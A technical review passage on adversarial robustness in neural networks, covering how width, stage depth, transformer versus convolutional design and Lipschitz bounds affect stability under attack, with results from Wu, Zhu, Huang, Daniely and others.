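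Even with exact distances, the experiments would test the law only indirectly, because the law sets an upper limit on stability. It allows wide networks to be more stable but does not predict that they will be. The widest four-layer network for CIFAR-10 is also far below the size at which the law would allow high stability. It has about 19 million weights, an eighth of $nd$ if every pixel value counts as a dimension. The experiments do add evidence that ordinary training achieves some of the extra stability that width allows, though results for trained networks are mixed on this question.

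### Necessary, not sufficient

Under its assumptions, the universal law shows that a small model cannot fit noisy data smoothly. It doesn't guarantee that a large one will, because even if the model class contains a smooth fit, training might produce a different function. *Beyond the universal law of robustness* (Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli, 2023) studied this for two simplified kinds of network, as von Berg and colleagues report.

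One setting was lazy training, where a network is so wide that its weights barely move from their starting values and training behaves like regression with a fixed kernel, the neural tangent kernel. They proved that enough parameters produce a smooth fit in that setting. The other was a random features model, where the hidden layer keeps its random starting weights and training adjusts only the last layer. In this model, having enough parameters does not make the fit smooth. So a model can satisfy the law's condition on size and still not be robust. It is still an open question whether ordinary gradient descent on a full network tends to find stable classifiers.

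A model also doesn't need to be large if it never fits the noise. If training stops when the error reaches $\sigma^2$, then $\gamma=0$ and the bound no longer applies. Bubeck and Sellke note this and cite experiments by Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) in which early stopping helped adversarial training.

The exception may matter a good deal for language models. Von Berg and colleagues suggest that current ones have the capacity to drive training loss close to zero, and that the law may help explain why they generalise, but this seems doubtful for models that see most of their text about once. Chinchilla, described by Hoffmann and colleagues in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. The training loss of a model trained this way probably never falls below the noise level of its text, in which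 case the law sets no minimum on the model's size.

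## Does widening a network make it more or less robust?

A wide network can fit its training data smoothly, but training may not find such a fit, and researchers disagree about how width affects the robustness of trained networks. Wu and colleagues argue that widening makes predictions less stable, while Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Robustness in deep learning* that beyond a certain width it makes networks more robust. Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different measures, or from treating an upper bound on instability as the actual instability. In adversarially trained image classifiers, widening usually raises robust accuracy.

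### Wider networks under adversarial training

Wu and colleagues trained WideResNet-34, a 34-layer image classifier with adjustable width, on CIFAR-10. Increasing its widening factor from 1 to 10 gives it roughly a hundred times as many weights. They used TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises changes in the predicted probabilities instead of increases in the loss. Its robustness weight $\lambda$, usually set to 6, is therefore on a different scale from the robustness weight in the ordinary objective.

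At $\lambda=6$, the wider network had lower perturbation stability (67.25% against 69.33%) but higher robust accuracy (54.18% against 47.81%) under a 20-step PGD attack with an $L_\infty$ radius of 8/255. Its accuracy on unperturbed images was also higher, at 84.90% against 76.26%. These figures are enough to divide the test images into four groups:

| Of 100 test images | Factor 1 | Factor 10 |
|---|---|---|
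| Correct and stable | 47.8 | 54.2 |
| Correct, unstable | 28.5 | 30.7 |
| Wrong, stable | 21.5 | 13.1 |
| Wrong, unstable | 2.2 | 2.0 |

The wide network has more stable correct predictions. Its overall stability is lower only because it makes fewer stable mistakes, which is not really a defect.

The attack may also exaggerate how stable the mistakes are. Standard PGD raises the loss for the true class, which need not push an already misclassified image towards a different wrong class. In the narrow network, 91% of the wrong predictions stayed the same under attack, compared with 63% of the correct ones. If this gap is an artefact of the attack, networks that make more mistakes will look more stable than they are.

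Wu and colleagues tried six values of $\lambda$ with TRADES, and at every one the share of correctly classified images with stable predictions was slightly higher at width factor 10 than at factor 1. With ordinary adversarial training, the share instead fell from 62% to 59% at $\lambda=1$, and it also fell at the four larger values. The comparison puts wide networks at a slight disadvantage, because the extra images they classify correctly are probably harder ones that lie near the decision boundary. Still, the results for ordinary adversarial training are some evidence that widening meaningfully reduces stability.

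### Choosing the robustness weight again

A larger $\lambda$ can recover some of the lost stability. The best value with TRADES was 9 at width factor 1, 12 at factor 5 and 18 at factor 10. At $\lambda=18$, the widest network had a perturbation stability of 72.04% and a robust accuracy of 56.43%, but its ordinary accuracy fell by 2.7 points. Researchers had often tuned $\lambda$ on a small network and reused that value on a large one, which put the large one at a disadvantage.

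Searching for $\lambda$ on a wide network is expensive, so Wu and colleagues adjust it during training. They first tune a thin network and record $\zeta$, the ratio of its ordinary loss to its robustness penalty (before multiplying by $\lambda$) at the end of training. When training the wide network, they update $\lambda$ after each batch to keep the same ratio:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\left(\lambda+0.1\left(\zeta-\frac{\text{ordinary loss}}{\text{robustness penalty}}\right),\,0\right)$$

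A wide network fits the images more easily, so its ordinary loss is lower and the ratio tends to fall below $\zeta$. The rule then raises $\lambda$. With $\zeta=30$, taken from a network with a widening factor of 0.5, the rule produced $\lambda$ values of 9.12, 14.37 and 16.43 for the three widths, close to those found by hand. The widest network reached 56.46% robust accuracy after 50 GPU hours in total, while the manual search took 192 hours to reach 56.43%.

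The benefit of a larger $\lambda$ depends on the attack, however. Wu and colleagues also ran three others, including one by Carlini and Wagner that works on the gap between class scores:

| Attack | Factor 1, $\lambda=6$ | Factor 10, $\lambda=6$ | Factor 10, $\lambda=18$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 47.92% | 54.23% | 56.29% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 44.95% | 54.02% | 54.57% |
| FAB | 44.31% | 52.68% | 54.06% |
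| Square Attack | 49.25% | 57.64% | 58.04% |

Widening the network added between 6 and 9 points under every attack. Raising $\lambda$ added 2 points under PGD but only about half a point under two of the other attacks. Testing only with PGD therefore exaggerates how much $\lambda$ matters relative to width.

Most of the gain from width came between factors 1 and 5. With the best $\lambda$ for each width, robust accuracy under PGD was 48.01% at factor 1, 55.61% at factor 5 and 56.43% at factor 10. Going from factor 5 to factor 10 roughly quadruples the number of weights but added less than one point. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, factor 10 was slightly worse than factor 5 at $\lambda=6$ but 1.4 points better when each used its best $\lambda$.

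### What the gradient bound proves

Wu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the loss of stability. They consider a fully connected network with $H$ hidden layers of $m$ units, in lazy training, and prove that the gradient of its loss with respect to the input has a norm of at most order

$$\sqrt{mH}$$

throughout a small ball around the input. They conclude that the local Lipschitz constant grows as the square root of the width. But this is only an upper bound. A gradient that stays at 1 for every width satisfies it, and so does one that shrinks.

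The factor $\sqrt m$ comes from the output layer. The proof uses a starting scheme from Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, where the output weights have variance 1 and the hidden weights have variance $2/m$. The vector $a$ of $m$ output weights therefore has norm about $\sqrt m$. Write $D_l$ for the matrix that keeps the active units of layer $l$ and sets the others to 0. Then the gradient of the score is

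$$\nabla f(x)^\top=a^\top D_HW_H\cdots D_1W_1$$

The proof bounds this by roughly the norm of $a$ times the largest factor by which the other layers could stretch any vector. If the output weights had variance $1/m$ instead, $a$ would have norm about 1 and the same proof would give a bound of $\sqrt H$, which does not depend on width. That change divides every score by $\sqrt m$, so it does not change any predictions at the start of training.

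Even with the original scaling, the gradient of a random network does not grow with its width. Follow the squared length of the vector from the output back to the input. It starts at about $m$. In each hidden layer, switching off the inactive units halves it on average, and multiplying by the weights doubles it again. The first layer has only $d$ inputs, so there the multiplication changes the squared length by a factor of $2d/m$ instead of 2. The result is

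$$m\cdot\frac dm=d$$

and a typical gradient has norm $\sqrt d$. With 100 inputs, this is 10 whether the layers have 10,000 units or a million, although the norm of the output weights rises from 100 to 1,000.

Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, settle the matter for the steepest point as well as the typical one. For random networks with the same scaling and no offsets, they prove upper and lower bounds that match up to a constant:

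$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\asymp\sqrt{d\,\ln(eH)}$$

This is the global Lipschitz constant for Euclidean distance, and it does not depend on width. It grows with depth, but only by 40% from 2 hidden layers to 10. The theorem applies only to very wide layers, with width $m$ at least of order $dH^6\ln(eH)$. For 10 hidden layers, that is about three million times the input dimension $d$. With nonzero offsets, the upper bound also has a term that grows very slowly with width, so width may still have some effect in that case.

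None of this covers trained networks, whose weights are no longer random. Wu and colleagues' theorem allows the weights to move somewhat, but only for tiny perturbations. It requires $\epsilon$ to be below a small constant divided by $H^6(\ln m)^3$, which for 10 layers of 1,000 units is about $3\times10^{-9}$ times that constant.

They also measured the gradient during adversarial training, taking the largest value along each 10-step attack, and it was generally larger in wider networks. This is better evidence than the theorem because it comes from the networks they trained. The larger gradients mean that the loss was steeper, but the decision boundary wasn't necessarily closer, because larger scores alone can make the loss steeper.

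### Random networks are fragile at any width

To tell how close the boundary is, one has to compare the gradient with the score. In a random network scaled as above, the score typically has about the same size as the input, $\|x\|$, and the gradient has norm $\sqrt d$. If the gradient stays nearly constant along the way, a step of length about

$$\frac{\|x\|}{\sqrt d}$$

against the sign of the score will change the prediction. Width does not appear in this expression. For a 32 by 32 colour image, $\sqrt d$ is about 55, so the step is about 2% of the length of the input.

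A series of papers has proved this estimate under progressively weaker conditions. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ^2 Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) proved it for networks whose layers get narrower from input to output. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) showed that one step along the gradient is enough to find an adversarial example in two-layer networks, provided the width is less than exponential in the input dimension. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) extended the result to deeper networks and explained it by showing that these networks are nearly linear around a typical input, with deviations from linearity that shrink as the layers widen. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) removed the remaining conditions on width.

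All four results concern fully connected networks. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, proved that nearby adversarial examples also exist in random convolutional networks, with no upper limit on width. In the simplest version of his proof, every activation function is odd, meaning that $\rho(-t)=-\rho(t)$. Negating the input then negates the score, so of all the rotated copies of an input, half have a positive score and half a negative one. By isoperimetry, almost every copy is close to one with the opposite sign. The distribution of the first layer's random weights favours no direction, so the original input is as likely as any rotated copy to be close to an input with the opposite sign.

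This argument needs only the first layer to be random. There can be any number of later layers, of any width, with any weights chosen independently of the first layer. Training breaks this independence because it adjusts the later layers to suit the first.

Daniely's proof does not provide a way to find the adversarial example. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved that a single gradient step of about the minimum length finds one with probability at least 95%, but their proof requires a smooth activation function, a fixed depth, and channel counts that do not grow too much from one layer to the next. Their theorem and Daniely's theorem for ReLU networks both require the number of input channels to grow with the logarithm of the image size. A colour photograph has only three channels, so both theorems have limited relevance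 to ordinary image classifiers.

This minimum length is the distance at which a random linear classifier changes its prediction, so a random network of any width is about as fragile as that classifier. This gives a baseline for the start of training, but we cannot infer from it whether a trained network will be fragile, because a random network has not learned any classes.

### Average sensitivity and initialisation

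Zhu and colleagues study the average sensitivity of a network, which they call perturbation stability even though a higher value means a less stable network. For a random perturbation $\delta$ of length at most $\epsilon$, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\delta,\theta}\,\big\|\nabla f(x)^\top\delta\big\|$$

With a single score, this is about $0.8\,\epsilon/\sqrt d$ times the average norm of the gradient. If the score is nearly linear, a random perturbation of an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, therefore changes the score about 1/35 as much as the worst perturbation of the same length. This ratio is the same for every network with the same input size, so averaging over directions cannot explain why Zhu and colleagues reached a different conclusion from Wu and colleagues.

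They prove upper bounds for three common ways of setting the starting weights, which differ only in the variance of the random numbers. For a network with $L$ layers, $m$ units per hidden layer, $d$ inputs and $o$ outputs, the bounds on average sensitivity divided by $\epsilon$ are as follows:

| Initialisation | Variance in first, middle and last layers | Upper bound, constants omitted |
|---|---|---|
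| LeCun | $1/d,\;1/m,\;1/m$ | $\left(\sqrt{\frac{L^3m}{d}}\,e^{-m/L^3}+\sqrt{\frac od}\right)\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\right)^{L-2}$ |
| He | $2/d,\;2/m,\;2/m$ | $\sqrt{\frac{L^3m}{d}}\,e^{-m/L^3}+\sqrt{\frac od}$ |
| NTK | $2/m,\;2/m,\;1/o$ | $\sqrt{\frac{L^3m}{o}}\,e^{-m/L^3}+1$ |

In each bound, only the first term depends on width. Apart from fixed factors it is $\sqrt m\,e^{-m/L^3}$, whose logarithm is $\tfrac12\ln m-m/L^3$. The slope of the logarithm is zero at

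$$m=\frac{L^3}{2}$$

The bound rises until the width is about half the cube of the depth, then falls towards a constant. The peak is at 32 units for 4 layers and 500 units for 10 layers, although the omitted constants could move it a lot.

Zhu and colleagues describe the rise as the under-parameterised regime and the fall as the over-parameterised one. The formula does not support that reading because it does not include the number of training examples. A network for MNIST with 10 layers and 500 units per layer has about 2.4 million weights, 40 times the number of training images, yet it is only at the peak.

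The peak is also absent from random networks before training. With He initialisation, consider how far a perturbation of length 1 moves the network's outputs. On average, the first layer multiplies the squared length of the perturbation by $m/d$, each middle layer leaves it unchanged, and the last layer multiplies it by $2o/m$. The mean squared change is therefore

$$\frac md\cdot1\cdots1\cdot\frac{2o}{m}=\frac{2o}{d}$$

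at every width and depth, provided layers have more than a few units. Average sensitivity divided by $\epsilon$ cannot exceed the square root of this number, which matches the constant term in the table. The first term, with its peak, is slack at the start of training. So is the factor $L^{3/2}$, on which Zhu and colleagues base their claim that depth harms robustness under He and NTK initialisation.

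Their claim that depth helps under LeCun initialisation has a different problem, which is that the LeCun network is less sensitive only because its scores are smaller. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. Multiplying the weights in each layer of a LeCun network without offsets by $\sqrt2$ therefore turns it into a He network and multiplies the scores by $2^{L/2}$, or 32 for 10 layers. Both networks make the same prediction for every input, so the LeCun network's boundary is no further away. The NTK network is another rescaled copy. The choice among the three can affect robustness only through training, which starts with larger or smaller scores and so may take a different path.

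Zhu and colleagues did find differences after training. They trained fully connected networks with 2 to 10 layers and widths from 16 to 16,384 on MNIST, without adversarial examples. At every depth, average sensitivity first rose with width and then fell. It increased with depth under He initialisation and decreased under LeCun initialisation. These results agree with the shape of the bounds, but something in training must have produced the rise. The formula also puts the peak for two-layer networks at a width of 4 units, narrower than any network they tried, yet the sensitivity of these networks still rose at first.

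One plausible cause is that very narrow networks fit the digits less well and give smaller scores. Smaller scores lower the average sensitivity without making the predictions more robust. Dividing each network's sensitivity by the gap between its top two scores would remove this effect.

### Outside lazy training

When the network is wide enough, the three initialisations lead to lazy training, in which the weights barely move. To study networks whose weights move a long way, Zhu and colleagues start from much smaller weights. They prove a bound on average sensitivity for two-layer networks whose starting weights have a standard deviation of order $m^{-c}$, where $m$ is the width and $c$ is at least 1.5. The bound requires the width to be much larger than the square of the number of training examples. For $c=2$ and a fixed training set, the bound falls at least as fast as $m^{-1.5}$ as the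 network widens, without rising first.

This favours wide networks, but the theorem covers only the early part of training. With starting weights this small, the scores begin close to zero, and closer still in wider networks, so the bound may be low because the network has not yet learned much. In the experiments, however, two-layer networks that started this way remained less sensitive than lazily trained ones after 50 passes through the data, and their sensitivity fell with width.

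Von Berg and colleagues measured a rise in class stability with width on CIFAR-10. This is stronger evidence that wide networks are more robust, because smaller scores alone cannot produce that rise.

### Very wide networks and noisy data

In lazy training, one can often calculate the function that a very wide network will learn. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, used this to study the prediction of a number from $n$ noisy examples. They measure the worst squared error within distance $r$ of a new input:

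$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sup_{\|x'-X\|\le r}\big|\hat f(x')-f^*(X)\big|^2\right]$$

where $f^*$ is the true function and $\hat f$ the learned one. If $f^*$ has smoothness $s$, roughly the number of derivatives it has, then for $s\ge1$ no method can guarantee an error smaller than order

$$r^2+n^{-2s/(2s+d)}$$

The first term remains no matter how much data there is, because an attacker can move the input to a point where the true function has a different value. The second term is the error from learning from a finite sample. With $d=5$ and $s=3$, ten times as much data reduces it by a factor of about 3.5.

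Hou and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide network reaches this rate after ordinary training, without adversarial examples, if training stops at the right time. The result requires $s>d/2$, which is a mild condition when $d$ is small, but for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 pixel values, the function would need more than 1,500 derivatives.

If training continues until the network fits every noisy label, the error is instead at least of order

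$$\log(nr^d)$$

when $nr^d$ is large. This quantity is roughly the number of training examples within an attacker's reach. Each has its own random noise, which the network has reproduced, and the attacker can move the input to the example with the largest error. The largest of 100 normal noise values is typically about 2.5 standard deviations, and the largest of 10,000 is about 3.9. More data therefore makes the worst error larger, even though it would make a smooth fit better.

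The error diverges as the number of examples grows. Hou and colleagues assume that the network is wide enough for lazy training, so their theorem does not compare wide networks with narrow ones. The density condition also requires many examples. With $d=5$ and $r=0.05$, it takes about three million to have one within distance $r$, using $nr^d=1$ as a rough estimate.

Their experiments used far fewer, at most 400 in the runs whose sizes they list, so the logarithmic bound does not apply to the five-dimensional experiments. The worst-case error still fell and then rose during training, on both artificial data and a diabetes dataset. The rise was large in one dimension, while in higher dimensions the error levelled off at a high value. They also trained an actual network with 100,000 hidden units on ten noisy points. Its output was smooth at the best stopping time and later developed sharp spikes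 at the training points.

A model with low average error can still have a large worst-case error. Hou and colleagues examine a specially modified kernel that fits all the noise, yet its average error goes to zero because it confines the noise to extremely narrow spikes. An attacker can still find these spikes, so the worst-case error diverges.

Gao and colleagues prove that adversarial training in the lazy regime, given a wide enough network, comes within a chosen margin of the lowest robust training loss available near the starting weights. For two layers and a margin of 0.1, their formula requires a width of about 650 billion units, ignoring constant factors. They also show that robustly fitting any $n$ examples takes a capacity of order $nd$, which agrees with the universal law, and they present this as support for using wider networks. Zhu and colleagues cite the same work as evidence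 that greater capacity harms robustness, which seems to be a misreading.

But a guarantee about training loss does not extend to new data. Hou and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Fu and Wang that adversarial training in the lazy regime reduces robustness if it goes on too long.

### Which conflicts are real?

The verdicts below concern width only.

| Result | Robustness measure | Training | Type of result | Effect of widening |
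|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, experiments | Perturbation stability and robust accuracy | Adversarial | Measurement | Stability falls slightly, robust accuracy mostly rises |
| Wu and colleagues, theorem | Local Lipschitz constant of the loss | Lazy | Upper bound | Undetermined |
| Dirksen and colleagues | Global Lipschitz constant | None | Matching upper and lower bounds | None in very wide networks without offsets |
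| Daniely; Daniely and Mehalel | Distance to a different prediction | None | Upper bound on the distance | Fragile across the widths covered |
| Zhu and colleagues, main theorem | Average sensitivity | Lazy | Upper bound | At most a constant in very wide networks |
| Zhu and colleagues, second theorem | Average sensitivity | Early, not lazy, two layers | Upper bound | Bound falls, possibly because scores are small |
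| Zhu and colleagues, experiments | Average sensitivity | Ordinary | Measurement | Sensitivity rises, then falls |
| Gao and colleagues | Robust training loss | Adversarial, lazy | Upper bound | Enough width guarantees a nearly optimal loss |
| Hou and colleagues | Worst-case squared error | Ordinary, lazy | Optimal rate if stopped early, growing lower bound if not | Not compared |

The theorems are consistent with one another. Two upper bounds can depend on width differently and both be true, and for random networks the matching bounds show that the bound growing with $\sqrt m$ is loose. The universal law is also compatible with random networks being fragile, because it applies to models that fit their data.

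The measurements on trained networks are harder to reconcile. Wu and colleagues found that wider networks were less stable. In contrast, Zhu and colleagues found that sensitivity fell beyond a certain width, and von Berg and colleagues found that wider networks had decision boundaries further from the data. Training may explain the difference, since only Wu and colleagues trained their networks against attacks. But the architectures and measures also differed, so these experiments cannot isolate the cause.

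In Wu and colleagues' experiments, widening the network from factor 1 to 10 made correct predictions slightly more stable under TRADES but less stable under ordinary adversarial training, with the same architecture, data and attack. The lazy-training theorems cannot explain this difference because they treat the network as a fixed kernel. Hou and colleagues list networks that learn their own features as an open problem. The wider network still had higher robust accuracy at every $\lambda$ under both methods.

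## Which other architectural choices change robustness?

Networks of the same size can differ in how their units are divided among layers and in what the layers compute. A fair test of such a choice would compare networks of equal size after identical training. Few experiments meet both conditions, partly because one design may fail to train with settings that work for another.

### Where capacity helps

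Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, varied the number of blocks in WideResNet-34-10, the network with widening factor 10 that Wu and colleagues also studied. The original network processes an image in three stages of five blocks each, with a lower resolution at each stage. Huang's team tried 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks in each stage and trained all 125 combinations adversarially on CIFAR-10. They trained every network the same way, but the networks differed in size.

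The most robust network had nine, seven and one blocks in its three stages. It had 22 million weights, about half as many as the standard network, which ranked 45th. Among networks with about 20 million weights, robust accuracy under PGD varied by about six points. Removing blocks from either of the first two stages lowered robust accuracy, while removing them from the last stage raised it. However, a network with no last stage scored two points lower than the standard one. Narrowing the last stage to 40% of its width worked about as well as shortening it and left only 17 million weights.

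For a test at nearly equal size, Huang and colleagues doubled the width of this narrowed network and compared it with an evenly widened one. These are the robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack:

| Training method | Even width, 66.5 million weights | Narrow last stage, 68.1 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 49.18% | 50.03% |
| TRADES | 51.83% | 53.46% |
| MART | 51.21% | 52.48% |
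| RST, with 500,000 extra images | 60.96% | 61.56% |

The gain is real but small, at 0.6 to 1.6 points. Under ordinary adversarial training and TRADES, about half of it came from higher accuracy on unperturbed images. The search for the best shape used the CIFAR-10 test images, which slightly favours the shape it selected. The narrow last stage gained between 0.4 and 1.7 points on CIFAR-100, which the search did not use.

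Huang and colleagues explain the gain by the Lipschitz constant. For random weights with standard deviation $\sigma_j$ and layers of $h_j$ units, they prove that its expected value is at most

$$\prod_j\big(\sqrt{h_{j-1}}+\sqrt{h_j}\big)\,\sigma_j$$

This upper bound is also loose. With He initialisation and equal widths, every factor is $2\sqrt2$ whatever the width, so the bound for ten layers is about 33,000. Dirksen and colleagues showed that the true constant of a very wide random network without offsets hardly grows with depth.

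Narrowing the last stage made the trained network's output less steep and its predictions more stable. Narrowing the second stage also made the output less steep, but it didn't improve stability or robust accuracy. Steepness alone therefore can't explain why narrowing the last stage improves stability.

*RobArch* (2023) found a similar pattern in four-stage networks, which were most robust when depth increased over the first three stages and dropped sharply in the fourth. It also found that combining the individually best settings did not produce the best network, so gains from separate design rules don't simply add up.

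An experiment without adversarial training gave the opposite result. *RobustART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) sampled smaller networks from three large ImageNet networks and found that those with a deeper last stage were more robust to attacks. But the deeper networks were also larger, and networks sampled from the same large network shared weights. Training the same architectures with and without adversarial examples would show whether the training method explains the conflict.

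### Convolutional networks and transformers

A convolutional network slides small filters over an image, while a vision transformer cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a token. The transformer then mixes the tokens using self-attention, which replaces each token with a weighted average of all of them.

Tang and colleagues trained 49 ImageNet models from 15 families for 100 epochs each, with the same data augmentation and type of learning-rate schedule. At comparable sizes, transformers did better under adversarial attack, and convolutional networks did better on naturally corrupted images. Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows, behaved more like a convolutional network.

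The training was not fully equal, because most convolutional networks used the optimiser SGD, while the transformers used AdamW because they can fail to train with SGD. The choice of optimiser affects robustness a good deal. Switching MobileNetV3, a small convolutional network, to AdamW raised its score under one PGD attack from 11.4 to 21.6, but switching ResNets made them less robust in most tests.

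Despite their lead, the transformers also did poorly under attack in absolute terms, because none of these models had adversarial training. A standard transformer, ViT-B/16, scored 22.3% under the combined attacks at the smallest radius (0.5/255 for $L_\infty$ attacks) and 0.06% at the next radius (2/255). Under PGD, the transformer DeiT beat the convolutional network ResNeXt at the smaller radius but lost to it at the larger one.

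These scores are presumably the share of initially correct predictions that stay correct under attack. They can't be robust accuracies, because one adversarially trained ViT-B/16 scored 75.8% under attack with only 74.7% accuracy on clean images, and robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy.

How ViT-B/16 compares with ResNet-50 on natural corruptions depends on the training recipe. With the shared recipe, ViT-B/16 had 66.7% accuracy and a corruption score of 30.0, compared with 76.3% and 41.4 for ResNet-50. A recipe designed for transformers raised ViT-B/16 to 75.1% and 41.5, which closed the gap on corruptions, but its score under the weakest attacks fell to 18.7%. Pre-training on the larger ImageNet-21K dataset raised ViT-B/16's corruption score to 50.2 but ResNet-50's to only 42.7.

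A comparison of a pre-trained ViT-B/16 with an ordinary ResNet-50 would put the transformer nine points ahead on corruptions, but it is eleven points behind when both models are trained with the shared recipe. Neither figure isolates the effect of architecture. Using one recipe for both models removes an obvious source of bias, but that recipe can still suit one design better than the other. These experiments therefore don't support a general ranking of transformers and convolutional networks.

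### Patches and image size

The first layer of a vision transformer multiplies every patch by the same matrix. The patches usually don't overlap, so each pixel is used once, and the layer can't stretch a perturbation more than the matrix does. The windows in a convolutional first layer do overlap. In a ResNet, they are 7 pixels wide and 2 pixels apart, so each pixel falls in about 12 windows, and the layer could stretch a perturbation up to 3.5 times as much as its matrix does, though training can compensate with smaller weights.

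Tang and colleagues' rankings include two transformers, ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, that were trained the same way, are nearly the same size, and differ mainly in patch size. ViT-B/32, whose patches are 32 pixels wide instead of 16, ranked higher both under AutoAttack and under all attacks combined. Larger patches also mean fewer tokens (49 instead of 196 for a standard ImageNet image), so the comparison can't separate the effect of patch size from that of token count.

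Larger input images made the sampled convolutional networks less robust to attack. In the EfficientNet family, where larger models take larger images, robustness under PGD fell as model size increased for $L_\infty$ perturbations but rose for $L_1$ and $L_2$.

Geometry could account for the rise. Suppose every pixel becomes a block of four identical pixels, and a linear classifier averages each block. Its predictions stay the same, but the distance to the boundary doubles in $L_2$ and quadruples in $L_1$. The distance doesn't change in $L_\infty$, so geometry doesn't explain the fall there, which may occur because larger networks rely more on fine detail.

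### Why attention has no global Lipschitz constant

Self-attention is easiest to analyse when each token is a single number. Dot-product attention, the standard kind, then gives token $i$ the output

$$f_i=\sum_j P_{ij}x_j,\qquad P_{ij}=\frac{e^{a x_i x_j}}{\sum_k e^{a x_i x_k}}$$

where $a$ comes from learned weights. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that this function has no global Lipschitz constant. When $x_i=0$, all $n$ weights $P_{ij}$ are equal, and the derivative of $f_i$ with respect to $x_i$ is

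$$a\,\mathrm{Var}(x_1,\dots,x_n)+\frac1n$$

For $a=1$ and the tokens 0, 100 and −100, the derivative is about 6,667. Moving the first token from 0 to 0.01 changes its weights from a third each to 24%, 67% and 9%, and its output from 0 to 57.5. The derivative grows without bound as the other two tokens move further apart.

If the tokens must stay within a bounded region, the Lipschitz constant is finite. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) proved in *How Smooth Is Attention?* that for $n$ tokens it is at most of order $\sqrt n$, and that this rate is tight for sequences of reasonable length. For very long sequences, they found matching upper and lower bounds that do not depend on $n$. According to the systematic review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), the bound grows with both the norm of the input and the sequence length. In the example, making the tokens ten times larger makes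 the derivative about a hundred times larger.

*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that the restriction to bounded inputs hardly matters in practice, because a real transformer has a finite set of possible inputs. This ensures that a Lipschitz constant exists, but a useful certificate needs a small one. For 1,024 tokens, the factor of $\sqrt n$ in each layer's bound is 32, and over twelve layers these factors alone multiply to about $10^{18}$.

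Kim and colleagues also proposed a version of attention that has a global constant. It transforms both tokens of a pair with the same matrix $W$ and weights the pair by $e^{-\|W^\top x_i-W^\top x_j\|^2}$, apart from scaling. A distant token gets almost no weight, so it can't make the output change sharply. For changes measured by $L_\infty$, the part of their bound that depends on sequence length is about 18 for 1,024 tokens and 26 for ten times as many, before multiplying by the norms of the weight matrices.

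Such changes have not yet made transformers easy to certify. Brau, Piras and colleagues wrote in *Lipschitz Thinking* (October 2026) that they knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Normalisation, experts and rounding

Layer normalisation shares this problem with attention. It subtracts a token's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so it greatly magnifies small changes to a token whose coordinates are nearly equal. Implementations limit the magnification by adding a small constant to the variance, but with a constant of 0.00001 it can still reach a factor of about 316. Layer normalisation also bounds the length of each token, so an attention layer placed directly after it receives bounded inputs. Batch normalisation divides by fixed numbers once training ends, so it acts as a linear layer with an offset, and its magnification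 is bounded.

A mixture-of-experts layer contains several small networks, the experts, and a router that sends each token to the experts with the highest scores. When two experts have nearly equal scores, a tiny change to the input can switch the token from one to the other and make the output jump. A layer with such jumps has no Lipschitz constant, even on bounded inputs.

Quantisation stores numbers with fewer digits. Rounding the activations also makes the network's function discontinuous, but each jump is at most one rounding step. Rounding only the weights leaves the function continuous but moves the decision boundary.

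These facts limit what one can prove from a Lipschitz constant, but they do not show that trained models with such components are less robust, because the jumps may be small or far from typical inputs. To measure the effect of quantisation, for example, one would attack the same trained model before and after rounding, with attacks designed for each version.

### Networks built to be 1-Lipschitz

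A designer can avoid these problems by using only layers that never enlarge a difference, which gives the whole network a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. These networks often use orthogonal matrices, which satisfy $W^\top W=I$ and preserve every length. Other matrices with norm at most 1 also satisfy the bound, but they can shrink differences too much. If each of 32 layers shrank differences by 10%, only 3% of the original difference would remain, and the class scores would barely differ.

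Brau and colleagues describe three ways to keep the matrices orthogonal during training:

- **A penalty.** The loss includes a multiple of $\|W^\top W-I\|^2$. With a suitable step size, each step on the penalty changes a singular value $s$ to $s(3-s^2)/2$, which takes 0.5 to 0.999 in four steps. Training on the main loss keeps pulling the weights away, so the result is only approximately orthogonal.
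- **A formula.** The network computes $W$ from unrestricted numbers $\theta$, for instance as $W=\exp(\theta-\theta^\top)$, which is orthogonal for every $\theta$. In two dimensions, this is a rotation. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) uses reflections instead, which need no iterative approximation.
- **A restricted update.** The optimiser starts from an orthogonal matrix and multiplies it by a small rotation at each step.

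In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) used the third method and replaced convolutions with shifts, which move some channels of the image by one pixel. They proved that when the image wraps around at its edges, a single-channel convolution preserves all lengths only if it is a shift, possibly with a change of sign.

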